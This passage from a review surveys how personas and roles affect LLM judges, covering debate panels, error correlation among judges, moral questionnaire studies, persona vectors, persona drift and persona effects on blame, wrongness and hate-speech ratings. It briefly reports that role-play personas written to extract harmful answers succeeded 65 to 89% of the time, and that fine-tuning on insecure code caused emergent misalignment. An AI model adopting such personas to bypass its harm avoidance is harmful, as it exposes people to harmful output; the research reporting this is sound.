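Chan and colleagues concluded that different roles are essential, but the gain was only five of 80 questions for ChatGPT and two for GPT-4. When ChatGPT agents with different roles spoke simultaneously instead of in turn, accuracy was 55%, only one question better than a single judge. Changing the order of speaking thus had nearly as large an effect as the roles.

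The comparison also mixes the name of a role with its content, because both agents in the same-role panel had only the title "Annotator", while the varied roles came with descriptions. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), which reran ChatEval, prints a prompt for the General Public role that calls the agent "interested in the story and looking for updates on the investigation". This description has little to do with judging answers to general questions, but it is more than a title. A fairer control would have given both agents the same full description, for example by pairing two critics. The temperature was also zero, so two identical agents had little chance to differ.

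Later summaries have made the result sound stronger. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey, reports that ChatEval's debates improved correlation with human ratings by roughly 10% to 16% over a single judge. Those percentages match ChatEval's comparison with G-Eval, a different judging method. On the dialogue task where Chan and colleagues measured correlation, debate raised GPT-4's average correlation from 0.658 to 0.684, a gain of 4%.

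A panel helps most when its members make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine if their errors are unrelated and as one if they always fail on the same items. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, using 1,000 items with 100 human labels each. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent judges. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its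 best member.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation between judges, 0.21, but their ten judges still provided only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

These were different models, whereas a panel that differs only in its roles uses the same model throughout, so its judges' errors should overlap more. *SynthAVE* (2026), which combined 21 pairings of models and prompts to check product data, measured an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. It concluded that changing the prompt adds little compared with changing the model family. At a correlation of 0.53, nine judges would be equivalent to 1.7 independent ones. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers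 from one model, but the task was solving reasoning problems rather than judging. Neither figure comes from a panel of personas, so they give only a rough idea of what roles could add.

*Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) reports more favorable results for role panels. When 31 personas judged how similar stories were, majority votes beat nearly every individual persona. One group of personas had the five weakest individual members but produced the better majority vote, as would be expected if its members made more varied mistakes. Choosing the best personas in advance helped little. A selected panel of eight scored 82.0% on the data used to pick it but 70.5% on new data, about the same as the full panel's 70.3%.

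But combining several judgments can improve on individual ones even without roles. When Yamauchi and colleagues averaged five scores that GPT-4o gave to the same prompt, the average had a correlation of 0.666 with human judgments, compared with 0.635 for a single score at temperature zero. To show that the roles help, a panel of nine roles should therefore have to outperform nine combined samples from one judge with no role, at the same cost.

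Designers may also want personas to reproduce the range of opinion among real people, but simulated respondents usually vary less than people do. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reviews 19 studies in which models imitated particular individuals from detailed personal data. The imitations' answers correlated with the real individuals' answers at only about 0.2 and varied less from one another than the real people's did. Mohtadi and colleagues cite similar findings for simulated annotators. The problem may be partly due to how the personas are designed. *Persona Generators* (2026) used a search program to improve the code that writes personas, and the resulting sets came closer to the spread of human traits than those from earlier methods. The study tested simulated populations, so it doesn't show that a panel built this way would judge more accurately.

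Even a truly varied panel may be wrong for a designer who wants one particular standard. In the earlier formula, the baseline judge gave the killing 5 and the judge with low moral weight gave it 8.2, while both gave sneaking 7. The average for the killing is 6.6, so a panel of the two prefers sneaking, although the second judge alone would have chosen the killing. The judges agree about how useful each move is, so averaging their scores corrects no mistake and restores part of the moral deduction that the designer was trying to remove.

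## Personas and answers to moral questionnaires

A strict or lenient role changes how generously a judge scores overall. Whether a role can also change moral weight, the points a judge deducts for real-world wrongdoing, is a separate question. Some of the largest relevant experiments use questionnaires, in which researchers give a model a persona, ask it about right and wrong, and measure how much its answers change. Personas do change the answers, but those about harm and fairness change less than those about loyalty, authority or purity. A designer may therefore find it hard to make a judge ignore a killing by giving it a role.

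### The five moral foundations

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) is based on a psychological theory that traces moral intuitions to five concerns, called foundations. Harm (or Care) is about suffering and protecting the weak, and Fairness is about rights and cheating. Loyalty is about standing by one's group, Authority is about respect for rank and tradition, and Purity is about disgust and the sacred.

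The questionnaire has 30 scored questions, six for each foundation. Half ask how relevant a consideration is when the respondent decides what is right or wrong, such as "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally". The other half ask how much the respondent agrees with a statement, such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn." Respondents answer on a six-point scale, usually numbered 0 to 5, and each foundation's score is the average of its six answers. Some versions add two attention checks. One asks about the moral relevance of being good at maths, which an attentive person should rate low.

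People tend to score higher on Harm and Fairness than on the other three moral foundations. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, report the average scores of 1,282 Norwegians. Converted to a scale from 0 to 5, these are about 3.5 for Harm and Fairness, 2.7 for Authority, 2.6 for Loyalty and 2.3 for Purity.

### One hundred characters, thirty questions

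In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave the questionnaire to 15 models from six families (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT, Grok and Llama). Each model played 100 characters from descriptions of about a line each, and answered every question ten times as each character. The table shows average scores across the models with no persona and with three personas that the team picked because they caused large shifts.

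| Persona | Harm | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 |
| Christmas traditionalist | 4.20 | 3.61 | 3.96 | 4.58 | 4.40 |
| Hardcore football fan | 4.12 | 4.66 | 4.74 | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| Sceptical statistician | 2.91 | 3.51 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.02 |

The traditionalist's description mentions only a firm belief that Christmas belongs in December. Models given this role still scored more than two points higher on Authority and Purity, while their Harm scores barely changed. This gives some support to the idea that a short role can bring a whole set of attitudes with it.

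The statistician persona, whose description is about caution in interpreting a statistical technique, had a different effect. All five scores fell by between 0.9 and 1.2 points, with Harm falling the most. Because the drops were nearly equal, they look more like a general tendency to give low numbers, as a strict judge does, than a sign of unusual morals.

### Robustness and susceptibility

Costa and colleagues summarise each model with two numbers. Let $\sigma_{pq}$ be the standard deviation of the ten ratings that a model gives to question $q$ as persona $p$, and let $\tau_q$ be the standard deviation of the personas' average ratings on that question. Then

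$$R = \frac{1}{\text{average of } \sigma_{pq}}, \qquad S = \text{average of } \tau_q$$

The first average is over all personas and questions, and the second is over all questions. Moral robustness, $R$, is high when a model gives consistent answers under the same persona, and moral susceptibility, $S$, is high when its answers differ across personas.

Suppose a model answers the question about children and authority ten times as each of two characters. The traditionalist gives nine 4s and one 5, an average of 4.1. A tour guide gives nine 2s and one 3, an average of 2.1. Each set of ten answers has a standard deviation of 0.32, so $R$ is $1/0.32$, or about 3.2. Both averages are one point from their midpoint, so $S$ is 1.0.

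Real models gave similar values of $S$, from 0.66 to 1.04, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest. The paper names Llama 4 Scout as the least susceptible model in one place and GPT-4o Mini in another. Their values, 0.667 and 0.663, are too close to rank given standard errors of about 0.03 and 0.04.

$R$ varied far more, from about 3.3 for DeepSeek V3 and the two Grok models to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 33-fold range. The other Claude model scored 92, and no model outside the Claude family exceeded 28. Model family accounted for 96% of the variance in the logarithm of $R$.

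The 33-fold range in $R$ makes the models look more different than they were. As the worked example shows, a model that departs from its usual answer by one point in one of every ten tries has an $R$ of 3.2, so even the least robust models were fairly consistent. All of them ran at a temperature of 0.1, which keeps random variation low. Because $R$ is a reciprocal, it magnifies small differences among very consistent models. The average standard deviation ranged from 0.01 to 0.31 points, a span of 0.30, while $S$ spanned 0.38.

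Costa and colleagues also conclude that susceptibility doesn't depend on model family, but 15 models are too few to establish this. Family accounted for 54% of the variance in $S$. Assigning the 15 models to six families at random would account for about 36% on average, so the result could be due to chance ($p$ = 0.14), or it could be a real effect that a larger sample would confirm.

The designer of a language-model judge can reduce the effect of low robustness by averaging several scores, but averaging does not reduce the effect of susceptibility, because the persona shifts the average itself.

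### Answers that stay put

An earlier study seems to contradict this. In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) argue that models keep a default moral outlook whatever persona they receive. The seven models they tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and LLaMA 3 70B, are now old. Each model answered as 200 randomly generated people, and the team repeated this with new sets of people. Each persona specified sex, age, country, income, marital status, children, education, job, ethnic group and religion. On average, about 60% of the answers were for the same option.

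The team uses two measures. The inertia index of a foundation $d$ is

$$I(d) = 1 - \frac{H(p_d)}{\log_2 6}$$

where $p_d$ is the distribution of answers over the six options and $H$ is its entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are. The index is 1 if every answer is the same and 0 if the six options are equally common. An even split between two options gives 0.61.

Steerability is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of answers with and without personas. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and it is zero if they are identical.

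Harm and Fairness had high inertia and low steerability, with around 90% of the answers on two neighbouring options. The other three foundations had less inertia and more steerability. The difference in inertia held in all seven models, but the difference in steerability was less regular. In three of the six models with published figures (Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o), Harm or Fairness was more steerable than at least one of the other foundations.

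Lee and colleagues also tested whether the order of presentation mattered by randomising it for 60 personas. The foundations' scores in the two versions correlated at 0.77, which the team interprets as stability. But randomising the order reduced the gap between Harm's score and the model's average rating from 0.60 to 0.14, so some of the apparent moral outlook may have been prompt noise.

Individual attributes could still matter a great deal. Religion strongly affected how much weight a persona gave to tradition. Non-religious personas averaged 2.48 and Orthodox Christian ones 4.32, a difference of 1.42 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$). This result comes from another questionnaire, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, and from only three models. It is also the largest of the 28 possible comparisons between eight religious groups, whereas sex, which had almost no effect, allows only one comparison.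 Lee and colleagues caution that the models may be reproducing stereotypes of religious people.

### How much of the disagreement is real

The figures for each foundation agree well. The $S$ column gives the average of the values that Costa and colleagues published for their 15 models.

| Foundation | $S$ (Costa) | Inertia (Lee) | Steerability (Lee) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
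| Fairness | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Loyalty | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Authority | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Purity | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.43 |

Both studies find that personas change scores on Harm and Fairness the least. In the data from Costa and colleagues, the spread on these two foundations is about a third smaller than on the others, so the scores are still far from fixed. Lee and colleagues, however, describe the values as "deeply embedded and largely fixed".

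The personas probably explain part of this difference. A 45-year-old divorced Protestant clerk could hold almost any view about cruelty, so that persona gives a model little basis for departing from a common answer. "Traditionalist", "hardcore fan" and "skeptical" describe attitudes. Many of the characters that Costa and colleagues used also had no obvious bearing on morals (one is an app developer who dislikes a programming habit), but as a set they express more attitudes than demographic profiles do.

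The measures differ too. Inertia pools the six questions in a foundation, so a model that always answers 1 to three of them and 4 to the other three gets 0.61, even though its answers are the same under every persona. Low inertia on Authority could therefore partly mean that its questions are more varied. $S$ avoids this problem because it is calculated separately for each question. Inertia also combines the effect of the persona with random variation between samples, which $R$ and $S$ separate.

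Steerability can be at its maximum when $S$ is zero. This would happen if every persona moved an answer from 3 to 4, because the personas would all agree. The divergence also does not account for the order of the options, so a move from 4 to 5 counts as much as a move from 0 to 5.

In both studies, a ceiling effect may make scores on Harm and Fairness look more stable than they are. Without a persona, the models that Costa and colleagues tested already averaged more than 4 out of 5 on these foundations, so a more compassionate persona had little room to raise the score. On Authority, a persona could move the score a long way in either direction.

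No one seems to have tested both sets of personas on the same models with both measures, which would show how much each difference contributes. Until someone does, the safest reading is that random biographical facts change answers about harm only slightly and that characters with attitudes change them somewhat more.

### Personas that state their values

A persona can also describe the character's beliefs directly. Andersen and Dichas wrote one persona who cares above all that nobody suffers needlessly and everyone is treated fairly, and another who values loyalty, institutions and tradition. They gave both personas to six open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and had the models answer the Norwegian questionnaire.

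In the three models that passed the attention checks, switching between the personas changed answers by an average of 1.7 to 2.7 points per question on the six-point scale. Those are large shifts, but the persona descriptions nearly state the answers, so they work much like written criteria phrased as a description of a person.

Two of the models that failed the checks barely reacted to the personas. One of them chose a similar number for most questions, which put its averages near the human ones and could easily have been mistaken for a stable, humanlike morality. Resistance to a persona is therefore informative only if the model's answers depend on the content of the questions. A persona can also change whether they do. With the answer scale reversed, Qwen3-8B had about a 30% chance of passing the checks without a persona and about a 98% chance when it played an ordinary Norwegian survey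 respondent.

Costa and Vicente (2026) report in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that models gave lower scores for Harm and Fairness when playing openly toxic characters. So the models can represent someone who doesn't mind hurting people, but a random biography or job title doesn't describe such a person.

### Pretraining and safety training

Developers first train a language model to predict a vast amount of text (pretraining), then train it to be a helpful and harmless assistant (post-training). Lee and colleagues suggest that both stages make answers about harm and fairness hard to change. Pretraining favours the most common views in the text, and human feedback in post-training rewards caring and fair answers. If the human raters share a liberal outlook, their feedback would strengthen the model's emphasis on Harm and Fairness more than on Authority or Purity.

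Costa and colleagues attribute robustness to post-training, because it varies so much between companies and shows no clear link with model size. They attribute susceptibility to pretraining, because companies train on similar text and their models have similar values of $S$. They also conjecture that Claude's robustness comes from constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises its own answers against written principles. They inferred these explanations from finished models. A company's models share many things besides post-training, so similar robustness among them doesn't show that post-training is the cause.

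Costa and Vicente came closer to an experiment. They further trained four models on code with security flaws, which is known to cause bad behaviour on unrelated topics, and trained copies on secure code for comparison. The models then played the same 100 characters. Robustness fell by 75% on average after the insecure code and by 60% after the secure code. This fits the view that later training controls robustness, although it is surprising that harmless training reduced it so much.

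Susceptibility rose by an average of 70% after the training on insecure code. Pretraining can't be its only source, since this short extra training changed it by more than the whole gap between the most and least susceptible of the original 15 models. The models' answers had moved to the ends of the scale. GPT-4o gave a 0 or a 5 in 19% of its answers before the training and 73% after it. Extreme answers spread the averages out, so the rise doesn't mean that the models played their characters with more insight.

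A weaker version of the pretraining explanation is still plausible. Training on good medical advice lowered susceptibility by only 2% in one model and 13% in another, so ordinary post-training may leave susceptibility roughly at its pretraining level.

### Personas inside the model

Some researchers look for personas in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes as it processes text. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in the activations that correspond to a trait such as malice or flattery. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe the method. The model answers the same 20 questions under five system prompts that encourage the trait and five that discourage it. The vector $v$ is the difference between the average activations $\bar{h}$ in the two conditions:

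$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{neutral}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Adding a multiple $\alpha$ of the vector to the activations $h$ strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait, without changing the prompt.

In two small models, Izawa and colleagues traced most of a persona's expression to three attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. These heads mainly affected style and had little effect on factual content or instruction following. This would help explain why expert roles change how answers read more than how accurate they are. A persona may still change a judge's scores, since steering with vectors of this kind made judges harsher or kinder in *Persona Matters*.

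In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, recorded the average activations for each role, and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. The main direction was almost the same in all three models. It ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles that resemble the model's default character, the helpful assistant.

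The evaluator, reviewer and examiner personas were close to the assistant persona. The role assigned by a prompt that begins "You are an expert evaluator" is therefore close to what the model does anyway, which may be one reason such openings change so little. A game master's position is harder to guess, because the job combines refereeing and storytelling.

A character's distance from the assistant is a poor predictor of its values. Angels and demons were about equally far from it, but models playing demons gave more harmful answers to a later question. Personas written to extract harmful answers were much more effective than the demon personas, succeeding 65% to 89% of the time, while the same requests without a persona succeeded less than 5% of the time. These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that harm avoidance withstands role-play. Lee and colleagues limited their own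 conclusion to benign personas.

Lu and colleagues also added the direction they had found to the activations of two models before post-training. The models then described themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. The assistant character therefore seems to come from human characters in the pretraining data, and post-training selects and develops it. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to this character.

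### Personas that fade

A persona set at the start of a conversation may not last. In *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), seven models played eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. The user interviewed the character in some conversations and asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, in others.

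The characters faded in both, and faster when the user wanted help. The models' personality scores moved from the character's towards those of the same model with no persona. A program that looks for word patterns distinguishing answers with a persona from answers without one found about 41% fewer at the end of the conversations than at the start. The models also became more likely to refuse dangerous requests. Larger models kept their characters better, but none kept them completely.

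Lu and colleagues observed drift in the opposite direction. Their models started as assistants and moved away from that character when a user discussed emotional problems or the nature of AI. The two results are compatible because how assistant-like a reply was depended mostly on the user's latest message, and requests for bounded tasks kept the models close to the assistant. A long series of practical tasks would therefore tend to pull a model playing a vampire back towards the assistant character.

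Scoring moves is a practical task of this sort. If a judge scores a whole dungeon run in one conversation, a game-master role could weaken as the run goes on, and a killing in the ninetieth move might lower the agent's score more than the same killing in the first. This is an extrapolation, since the study used conversations with characters, not judges. But a designer can easily avoid the risk by starting a new conversation and restating the role for every move.

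### From statements to acts

All the questionnaire results are open to the objection that agreeing with a general statement is a different task from scoring an act. In the study by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet strongly agreed in more than 90% of their answers that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person could do. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) lists average ratings for some vignettes, the short descriptions of particular acts that psychologists also use. A reader could not have predicted from the general statement that a boy setting traps to kill stray cats would be rated 3.6, slightly below the 3.7 for a professor who gives a student a bad grade out of dislike.

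In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) compared the values GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed in a questionnaire with their verdicts on vignettes about concrete violations. Each model was reasonably consistent within the questionnaire and within the vignettes, but its abstract values contradicted its concrete verdicts. The finding may not carry over to newer models. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites psychological studies that found a similar gap in people, whose real moral decisions often differed greatly from their answers about hypothetical cases. It argues that no one should assume AI systems are free of this problem.

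The way a prompt expresses a value also matters when a model must choose an action. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) asked ten models either to select the action that best reflected a given value or to act as a person who held it. The models did consistently worse when they played the person, by up to 6.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The loss is modest, but it suggests that a designer who wants a model to apply a particular standard should state it instead of describing someone who holds it.

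Answers to a moral questionnaire may also be a poor guide to how a judge scores in a game role, because the items usually concern real life. One item in the questionnaire reads "It can never be right to kill a human being." A real game master could agree with it completely and still enjoy describing the death of a guard in the game. A judge playing that game master might give the same answer with or without the role and yet score the killing quite differently. Rating how wrong or blameworthy a particular act is comes closer to what a judge does, but the acts rated are also usually in the real world.

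## Roles and ratings of particular wrong acts

Several recent experiments had models rate particular acts, such as quarrels, hateful posts, lies and killings, while varying the persona or another part of the prompt. In some of them, the ratings moved most for acts that people argue about, while killing stayed near the top of the scale. A scale that stops at 100 can hide a change in how a model judges an act it already rates at 99, so it would be premature to conclude that no role will make a judge overlook a killing.

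### Who is to blame in a quarrel

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, used 131 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly towards a partner, relative or friend. They selected only disputes in which equal numbers of human annotators had blamed the narrator and the other party. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, LLaMA-4-Maverick and Qwen3-235B rated each dispute as outside observers, on a scale from 1 (the narrator is strongly to blame) to 5 (the others are strongly to blame). Each model played 500 personas that combined an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality profile.

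Ideology and personality had the strongest effects. Libertarian-left personas blamed the narrator least and authoritarian-right personas most. Personas high in openness or agreeableness blamed the narrator less, while conscientious ones blamed the narrator more. Social class made no significant difference, and gender and country made none in Claude and LLaMA.

The prompt explicitly called for these effects. It instructed the model to make its judgment reflect every aspect of its identity, and some personality descriptions contained moral or political views. For example, the open persona's "views are liberal", and the disagreeable one is a person of "immorality" and "selfishness". Such descriptions are close to written criteria, and they make it hard to separate personality from ideology.

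Every group of personas, including groups with opposite politics, made GPT-4o harsher on the narrator than it was with no persona. Personas made LLaMA-4-Maverick and Qwen3 more lenient. The table gives average scores for two of the models, with the persona scores based on 100 of the personas.

| Model | No persona | With personas | With personas, answer options reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.86 | 2.72 | 2.59 |
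| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 2.61 | 2.71 | 3.05 |

Adding a persona moved the average by 0.14 points in GPT-4o and 0.10 in LLaMA. Reversing the order of the two answer options, a form of prompt noise, moved it by 0.13 and 0.34. The average effect of a persona was therefore about as large as that of answer order in GPT-4o and smaller in LLaMA. However, the differences between ideologies have a consistent direction, which noise would not explain.

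The scale also measures only how a model divides blame between the two parties, not how much it assigns in total, so a persona that condemned both more severely would leave the score unchanged. The libertarian-left personas that Liu and colleagues describe as lenient are lenient only toward the narrator, and they put more of the blame on the other person.

Scores shifted much more when the models were asked to imagine being one of the people in the conflict. GPT-4o's average was 3.30 as the narrator and 1.82 as the narrator's opponent, and LLaMA's averages were 3.83 and 2.28. Changing sides therefore moved the score by about 1.5 points, roughly ten times as much as adding a persona. Making the judge a party to the conflict is likely to matter far more than giving an onlooker a biography. In the dungeon example, "You are the adventurer with the knife" would probably affect the ratings much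 more than "You are the referee".

### The profession of the person asking

The quarrels contained no grave crimes. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (Fourie, Ray and Manicom, 2026) covered a wider range, with ten kinds of act that correspond to the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten rules of common morality. Five of the rules forbid direct harms, such as killing or causing pain, and the other five forbid conduct such as deceiving, cheating and breaking the law.

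Each conversation began with four messages in which the user discussed work in one of 20 professions. The user named the profession once and expressed no moral views. In the fifth message, the user asked how wrong a single act seemed, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated every combination of profession and act 30 times, for a total of 12,000 conversations.

In this study, the user states a profession and the model has no role, so the results don't directly show how a role prompt affects a judge. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, call such self-descriptions "inquiry personas" and argue that the answer to a factual question should stay the same whoever asks it. It is less obvious that a moral rating should also stay the same.

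The study also had no neutral baseline, because in pilot tests the models attributed some profession to the user even after a generic introduction. The results therefore show how professions differ from one another, but not whether talking to a debt collector makes a model stricter than it would otherwise be.

GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of law-breaking differed by 36.2 points between the user professions that got the harshest and mildest ratings, and Gemini's differed by 21.7 points. Users who enforce rules for a living, such as repossession agents and debt collectors, tended to get harsher ratings, and community organisers got milder ones. A casino pit boss, who supervises gambling tables, got the highest rating for cheating from GPT-4.1-mini and the second highest from Gemini. Ratings of killing hardly varied by profession. Gemini's averaged 99.5 with a standard deviation of 0.45, so professions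 could differ by only a point or two.

One of the professions was a courtroom judge, and its effect depended on the model. When the user was a judge, GPT-4.1-mini rated law-breaking near the top of the scale and varied little between repetitions. Gemini's ratings were much lower and far more scattered, and it often refused to give one. Of the 66 ratings missing from the whole study, 58 were for law-breaking, and 44 of those were Gemini's. Hedged answers that included a number tended to give lower ratings than plain ones, so if Gemini had answered every time, its average might have been even lower and the difference between the models larger. The two models may have associated the word "judge" with different things, such as upholding the law or being used to hearing excuses for breaking it. A designer can't assume that writing "You are a judge" will make a model strict about rules.

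The acts in this study are also very vague. Breaking the law could mean jaywalking, a sit-in or armed robbery, so the model has to assume a particular case before rating it, and the user's profession may suggest which. For a community organiser, the likeliest case is perhaps a banned protest, and for a repossession agent, an illegal seizure of someone's car. The model could then apply the same moral standard in both conversations and still give very different ratings. This would also help explain why GPT-4.1-mini's widest range, 36.8 points, was for depriving someone of pleasure, which is about the vaguest of the ten acts. Killing is more specific. The quarrels used by Liu and colleagues were specific stories of about 200 words, so they left fewer details to be inferred from a persona.

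### Hate speech and the threshold for flagging it

Content moderation is a better test of what a persona changes, because people have already labelled the items. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six open models take the Political Compass, a 62-question test of political attitudes, while playing 200,000 characters. For each model, they selected the characters with the most extreme results and had the model play them while labelling content as hateful or harmless.

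On 10,000 written statements, accuracy averaged over the personas was within 1.3 percentage points of the baseline, but the personas differed in how readily they flagged statements. Llama-3.1-70B flagged 31.5% of the statements when given an authoritarian-right persona and 36.7% when given a libertarian-left one. The published rates are enough to calculate sensitivity ($d'$) and the criterion ($c$) with signal detection formulas. A positive $c$ here means the judge is reluctant to flag.

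| Judge | Persona | Hateful statements flagged | Harmless statements flagged | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Authoritarian right | 69% | 18% | 1.41 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Libertarian left | 72% | 20% | 1.42 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Authoritarian right | 74% | 17% | 1.62 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Libertarian left | 80% | 19% | 1.69 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Authoritarian right | 74% | 20% | 1.49 | 0.11 |
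| Llama-3.1-70B | Libertarian left | 84% | 24% | 1.69 | −0.13 |

In the first two models, the persona mainly moved the threshold. In Llama-3.1-70B, it moved the threshold by 0.24 and also raised sensitivity by 0.20, so the libertarian-left characters were somewhat better at telling hateful statements from harmless ones. Their accuracy was still one percentage point lower (77.9% against 78.9%), because they raised more false alarms and nearly four fifths of the statements in the sample were harmless.

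Civelli and colleagues also found that characters from the same political quadrant agreed with each other more than with characters from other quadrants, especially in larger models. A difference in thresholds alone would produce that pattern, so it doesn't show that the characters ranked the statements differently. Better evidence of different rankings comes from 688 hateful Reddit posts aimed at political groups, where the personas tended to protect their own side and play down attacks on their opponents. A difference in thresholds can't explain this, because a judge with a lower threshold would flag more attacks on both sides.

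*Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) reports a similar pattern for hate speech against six minority groups. Personas from the targeted group caught more of the hate speech, while personas from outside it were nearly always better at recognising harmless posts. More detailed personas narrowed the gap. A persona's threshold for calling a post hateful can therefore depend on which group the post is about, so adding a persona can change how a judge ranks posts about different groups.

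A persona sometimes makes a small model give the same answer to every item. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), Yuan, Nie and colleagues assigned the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One of their test sets contained about 20,600 tweets that people had labelled hateful or merely offensive. As an "ESFP", Qwen2.5-7B preferred "yes, this is hate speech" for every tweet. As an "ENFP", a type that differs by one letter, it leaned slightly towards "no". The two personas disagreed on 63% of the tweets.

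Yuan and colleagues also surveyed 293 people, who labelled 20 such tweets. People with the ESFP type called 67.5% of the tweets hate speech, and those with the ENFP type called more than 60% hate speech. The difference between the two types was small among people but far larger in the model's labels. Each persona had only one wording, so some phrase in the two descriptions, rather than the personality types, could have caused the model's result. Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed a similar collapse in the opposite direction when it labelled memes for Civelli and colleagues. With any of the four kinds of political persona, it caught fewer than 10% of the hateful memes, and its average accuracy fell from 63.8% to 57.3%.

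### Emotions and irrelevant stories

The size of these shifts can be compared with the effect of adding an emotion to the prompt, which Saim and Jiang tested in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026). They edited descriptions of everyday conduct, so that "Buying a purebred puppy" became "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy" in one version and began with "Feeling remorse" in another. Seven models rated how acceptable the conduct was on a scale from 1 to 7.

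Across 4,678 contested situations, positive emotions raised Qwen-3-8B's ratings by 1.21 points on average, and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. The 1.21-point rise is a fifth of the scale, about the same share as the gap between the professions at the two extremes in Gemini's ratings of law-breaking. Stronger models' ratings changed much less. GPT-5.1's rose by 0.12 with positive emotions and fell by 0.24 with negative ones, and Gemini-3-Flash's fell slightly with both.

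These figures probably overstate the effect of an incidental emotion. The rating prompt presented all three versions of a situation and told the model to consider how much the emotions changed the situation's acceptability, which encourages different ratings. Some of the rewritten sentences also began with "Out of anger" or "Out of compassion", which state motives, and motives matter morally. Remorse generally raised acceptability even though it is a negative emotion, and it did the same for all four human annotators in a smaller comparison.

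In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), Shaw, Hahn and colleagues used material less closely connected to the act, placing a short story before each moral question. The story could be pleasant (e.g. a leisurely breakfast), neutral (e.g. brushing hair after a party) or unpleasant (e.g. a smelly, drunken stranger at a station).

One experiment closely resembles a judge prompt because it put a story in the system message, where a role would normally go. The models then judged 500 everyday acts as good, acceptable or wrong. GPT-4.1 gave "wrong" an average probability of 55% with no story, 47% after a pleasant one, 61% after a neutral one and 87% after an unpleasant one. In Gemma-3-4B, an unpleasant story raised the figure from 51% to almost 100%.

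Few of the persona effects are that big. A grim role description could make a judge harsher through its mood alone, so an experiment on roles should also test an irrelevant opening with a similar mood. In a separate test with clear-cut choices, Shaw and colleagues told models to ignore morally irrelevant context. The instruction didn't consistently reduce the context's effect, and in two small models the effect grew.

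### Are grave harms harder to move?

The ratings of killing and law-breaking suggest that roles shift verdicts on contestable acts but leave verdicts on grave harms almost unchanged, which is roughly how Fourie and colleagues describe their results. Another experiment by Shaw and colleagues partly supports this pattern. Models chose between two actions in 687 clear cases, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run, and 680 ambiguous ones. The table shows the average absolute change, in percentage points, that an unpleasant story made to the probability of choosing an action.

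| Model | Ambiguous cases | Clear cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4 | 1.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.4 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.4 | 30.7 |

Three models fit the rule, but Llama-3.2-3B does not. With no story, Llama was nearly certain in clear cases, choosing the moral action 96% of the time. A few irrelevant sentences still lowered this rate, to 75% for a neutral story and 66% for an unpleasant one.

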